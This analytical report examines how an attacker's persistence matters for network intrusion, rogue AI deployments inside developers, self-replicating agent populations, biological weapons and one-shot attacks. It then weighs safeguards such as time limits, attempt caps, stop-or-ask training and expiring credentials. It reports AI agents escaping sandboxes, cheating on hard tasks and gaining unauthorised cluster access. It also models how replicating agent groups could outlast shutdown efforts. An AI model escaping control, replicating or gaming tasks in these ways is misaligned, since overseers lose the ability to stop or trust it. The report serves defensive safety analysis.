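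Isolation from the internet has a similar weakness. Anthropic believes its 2026 incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended. In the Hugging Face incident, agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes through the service that supplied their software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A machine with no network connection would be harder to escape from than one with a carefully guarded connection.

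Defenders can sometimes turn friction into something close to a hard barrier by limiting attempts. If the combination lock shuts permanently after ten wrong guesses, the thief has a 0.1% chance of opening it, no matter how patient they are. Friction also remains useful if it forces the attacker to spend time where someone might notice, but it loses most of its value when the attacker can do the tedious part in private.

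### Two questions about failure

How much persistence changes a threat depends mostly on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails and how much the attacker can learn from that failure for later attempts. The table gives a judgment for each of five threats.

| Threat | Cost of a failed attempt | Learning from failure | Effect of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Low in private, higher on a live network | Often a lot | Large |
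| Unsanctioned activity inside an AI developer | Low until staff respond | A lot if records survive | Large when the response is slow |
| Agents that sustain copies of themselves | Low for the group | A lot if copies share findings | Potentially large |
| Biological weapons | High | Often little | Small without skill and materials |
| An attack with only one chance | Total | None, except in rehearsal | Mostly in preparation |

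### Network intrusion

Attackers can do much of the work of an intrusion on their own computers. Carlini and colleagues had agents study copies of programs in isolated environments, where a failed idea used up tokens but alerted nobody. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

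The agents also got clear feedback when looking for flaws in how a program handles memory. A checking tool can confirm that a crash is real, and an agent can use that result to decide whether to keep looking. Such a tool doesn't detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. Mythos Preview found many of these mistakes too, but Carlini and colleagues could not check them as reliably.

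Skill can also make patience unnecessary. In one attack, Mythos Preview needed an identifier with about 4.3 billion possible values. It could in principle have tried them all, but it found a way to narrow the search to a few guesses.

Failures are riskier for an intruder on a live network, where each one may lead to discovery. A persistent attacker therefore has good reason to experiment in private first, as the Russian group GTG-20006 did when it tested its malware against security products.

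Defenders need to change two parts of their threat models. First, attackers may need much less training. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Second, defenders have less time to install a fix after it is published, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues recommend installing security updates faster, though this leaves less time to check that an update won't break anything.

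### Unsanctioned activity inside an AI developer

A rogue deployment is a group of agents running inside a company without its permission or oversight. METR studied this threat in February and March 2026, using the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an analysis of METR's report, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against active shutdown attempts.

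80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might do this because training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for appearing to have solved them. On METR's hardest tasks, agents routinely tried to cheat. A developer's threat model therefore has to include an agent that gets stuck on an ordinary task, as well as one with a hostile plan.

Failure sets such agents back little at first. A developer may launch the same model thousands of times, so a blocked agent loses only its own run, and later agents can use whatever it leaves behind. Failure becomes much more serious once the developer understands what is happening, because it can stop every copy of a model it controls, whereas a company that catches one human spy can't remove all the others at once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make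 up a model) of the model behind most of the attack.

The danger from persistence is greatest between the first violation and an effective response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These measures shorten the time between detection and shutdown, but an undetected agent can still continue.

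METR's assessment predates July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Newer models may therefore be better at starting a rogue deployment, and perhaps at defending one.

### Agents that sustain copies of themselves

Rogue replication is METR's name for a threat in which agents outside human control acquire money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of METR's analysis, says authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these agents.

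Persistence could help a population of agents even if most of its members fail. If each group of computers running the agents starts a new group at rate b per month, and authorities shut each one down at rate d, the average number after t months is

N × e^((b − d)t),

where N is the starting number. If b is greater than d, the chance that the whole population eventually dies out is (d/b)^N. With b = 0.25 and d = 0.2, a single group has an 80% chance of dying out, but ten groups have only an 11% chance. Losing one group costs the population little, and if the survivors know why it was lost, they can avoid the same mistake.

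If authorities shut groups down faster than new ones start, the population eventually disappears, but this could take years. With d = 0.3, a population of 1,000 groups would take about eleven and a half years to shrink to an average of one. With d = 0.5, it would take a little over two years. These rates are invented, and real shutdowns wouldn't be independent, since one discovery might expose many groups at once.

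The agents would also need enough skill to earn enough to cover their running costs. Agents that neglected their business, as some did in *MerchantBench*, might soon be unable to pay for their own computers. But a person could deliberately release agents that run on a downloaded model, which no developer could switch off, and help them through the difficult parts.

PulseAugur reports that METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for rogue replication and focused on broader abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy. That is sensible if agents would need those abilities to replicate. But a high score for general autonomy wouldn't show whether new groups of agents would start faster than authorities could remove them.

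### Biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried repeatedly to use biological weapons. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, and it tried again in 1993. That summer it also released anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in the city. Neighbors complained about the smell, but investigators later found no cases of anthrax. Genetic tests showed that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines. Another attempt with botulinum toxin, in a subway station in March 1995, also failed.

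Spraying the vaccine strain a thousand times would not have caused an epidemic. The cult lacked suitable material and the skill to recognize what was wrong. Its failures gave it little useful information, because when nobody falls ill, the cause could be almost any part of the process. Each attempt also took a lot of work and risked attracting the police.

The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Its first attempts against the leader of a rival religious group failed, and one badly injured a cult member. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

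Persistence mattered because a group that gave up after its biological failures would not have gone on to attack the subway. But persistence worked only when the cult switched to a weapon its chemists could make. A defender who looked only at the failed biological attacks might have dismissed the group as incompetent.

An AI agent's persistence would not remove these limits by itself. If a physical attempt takes six months, a group can make ten in five years. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the group has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 10% chance, that total rises to 65%. Advice that supplies missing skill is therefore more dangerous here than an agent's willingness to continue, though an agent that patiently diagnosed failures could provide both skill and persistence.

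Automation could make persistence matter more for biological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines its "Critical" biological threshold partly as a model's ability to carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention, using connected equipment. With such a model, repeated attempts would take much less human labor, but the attacker would still need materials, and each physical experiment would still take time.

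### An attack with only one chance

Some attacks, such as disrupting emergency communications during an invasion, depend on an opportunity that won't come again. If the attack fails, the defenders learn the method and the opportunity passes. Success therefore depends on skill at each step, and willingness to try again doesn't help.

Persistence can still help an attacker prepare. An attacker might spend months studying the target and rehearsing on a copy, where repeated failures matter much less than a single failure on the real target. Sandworm spent months inside Ukrainian networks before cutting the power in 2015. Defenders can make rehearsal less useful by changing their systems often or keeping some details secret, so that the copy no longer matches the real target, but the changes also make the system harder for its own staff to run.

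An AI system trying to escape its developer's control might also have only one chance, if the developer would notice any attempt, treat it as serious, and respond by shutting the system down or retraining it. Otherwise the system, or a later copy, can try again.

### How safety frameworks treat long autonomous operation

AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all once gave autonomy a more prominent place in their frameworks but later moved it into other categories.

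| Company | Earlier treatment | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Model Autonomy" was a tracked category | "Long-range Autonomy" is a research category with no threshold of its own |
| Anthropic | A threshold for autonomous replication | Part of the thresholds for automated research and sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for sustaining copies of itself | Part of the levels for AI research and for undermining human control |

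OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a severe threat such as a cyberattack. It makes autonomous replication a separate research category, explaining that the threat models for both were not yet mature enough. If a model has long-range autonomy and reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in a tracked category, such as cybersecurity, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developer intends).

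A good argument for this arrangement is that endurance alone does not make an agent dangerous, even if it can spend a month improving a recipe website. But the arrangement could miss an agent with moderate hacking skill that keeps trying until something works, because the agent might stay below every skill threshold. This gap matters less for OpenAI's strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the rule for combined capabilities already covers it. The arrangement is more likely to miss smaller and cheaper models.

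OpenAI also tracks a category only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow intrusion may not fit this description well, since defenders who noticed it could stop it at almost any point. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, includes the risk that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That risk covers the harm a persistent agent might do, but the framework doesn't set a level of persistence at which safeguards must change.

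Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a threshold for autonomous replication. In 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint for software tasks that take people two to eight hours, which was close to a threshold based on time horizon. The policy was rewritten in early 2026 and then covered autonomy mainly as a component of automated research and of sabotage by AI systems with extensive access. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tied its autonomy tests to a single capability threshold and compared the model with its own research scientists and engineers.

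Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself. Later versions dropped that threshold. The September 2025 version covers autonomy through AI research and "instrumental reasoning", which includes a model's ability to get around basic oversight. An agent could keep trying for months without being especially good at AI research or instrumental reasoning.

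A framework that bases safeguards on measured capability also fails if the company misjudges the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it will "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment.

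Testing before release may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had found long runs on networked systems hard to test in advance, and a 24-hour review can't include a run that lasts a week. OpenAI's existing tests also missed new kinds of failure in its long-running model.

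### Testing with large budgets and impossible tasks

Developers could test agents with at least as much time and as many tokens as real users or attackers would give them. Some of the tasks should be impossible by any permitted route, because an agent that always succeeds never has to decide whether to give up. Other tasks should be hard but possible, or the agent may learn that stopping is always the right answer.

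A developer needs about 3,000 runs of these tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one run in a thousand. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 3,000 runs would cost about $255,000. The delay may cost a company more than the tokens, especially if each run lasts days. Designers also have to make sure the impossible tasks really are impossible. The tests need strong isolation because they create the same conditions that led to the 2026 incidents.

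An alternative is to lengthen the time an agent may run in stages, such as an hour, then a day, then a week, and move on only after reviewing enough runs at each stage. This catches some failures before they can grow, but it delays the most valuable uses of a new model.

### Training agents to stop or ask

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge whether an agent completed a task and how it did so. The graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

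The size of the rewards matters. Take an agent that earns 1 for a legitimate solution and r for correctly reporting an impossible task, and loses c for calling a possible task impossible. If it has a chance s of solving a possible task by continuing, stopping earns more on average when its estimated probability that the task is impossible exceeds

(c + s) / (r + c + s).

With r = 1, s = 0.2 and no penalty for a false report, the agent should stop once it is 17% sure that the task has no legitimate solution. With a penalty of 1, it should continue until it is about 55% sure. A small penalty would teach agents to abandon difficult work, while a very large one would keep them trying on hopeless tasks. The calculation assumes that forbidden shortcuts earn no reward. If they earn the full reward, the agent has a reason to keep looking for one even when it is certain that no legitimate solution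 exists.

Kang and colleagues found that agents already often stop too early. Training them to stop more readily could make them worse at research, where the useful idea may come after many failures. Agents can avoid some of this loss by asking for help, but an agent that asks at midnight may sit idle until morning, and a user who gets too many questions may start approving everything.

### Limiting time and attempts

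A time limit works even if training fails. The next table uses invented rates. Each hour, the agent has a 20% chance of finishing an ordinary task and a 2% chance of finishing a difficult one. On an impossible task, it has a 1% chance per hour of breaking out of its permitted scope.

| Limit on the run | Ordinary tasks left unfinished | Difficult tasks left unfinished | Impossible tasks that lead to a breakout |
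|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26% | 89% | 6% |
| 24 hours | Under 1% | 62% | 21% |
| 100 hours | Almost none | 13% | 63% |

For ordinary work, a 24-hour limit has almost no downside and prevents about two-thirds of the breakouts that a 100-hour limit would allow, but it leaves most difficult tasks unfinished. This would mainly hurt research, where persistence is most useful. A one-day limit on the whole project would have cut short OpenAI's 88-hour search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

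Developers could set longer time limits for work that needs no outside access, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and shorter ones for agents that can send messages or change shared systems. They would have to apply the limits to a whole project as well as to each run, since agents can leave notes for later runs.

Limits on attempts can be more precise. An agent that has run a thousand failed experiments may be doing good science, but one that has tried three ways around the same access restriction probably needs a person to check it. Agents will sometimes reach the limit without doing anything wrong, for example when a faulty service keeps rejecting a valid request. If reaching the limit locks an account, an attacker could also trigger it on purpose to shut out the real user.

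### Credentials that expire

When passwords and access keys expire, a patient intruder loses some of its saved progress. An intruder who needs three working credentials at once, and finds them at random times averaging one a week, would have all three in about three weeks if none expired. If each expired after 24 hours, the wait would average more than two years. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced standing privileges (permissions that remain in place when nobody is using them) in its research systems.

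Credential expiry doesn't help much against an agent that needs only one credential for a few minutes, or that controls the system issuing credentials. It also fails if renewal is automatic, as it was for GTG-20006, and nobody checks whether the agent still needs access.

Credentials that expire partway through a long job interrupt legitimate work. An agent analyzing a year of climate data might lose access on the third night and have to wait for someone to renew it. Saving its progress would limit how much work is lost, but would also help a misbehaving agent resume. Developers can reduce that risk by storing results separately from access permissions, so that a new run has the old results but has to request access again.
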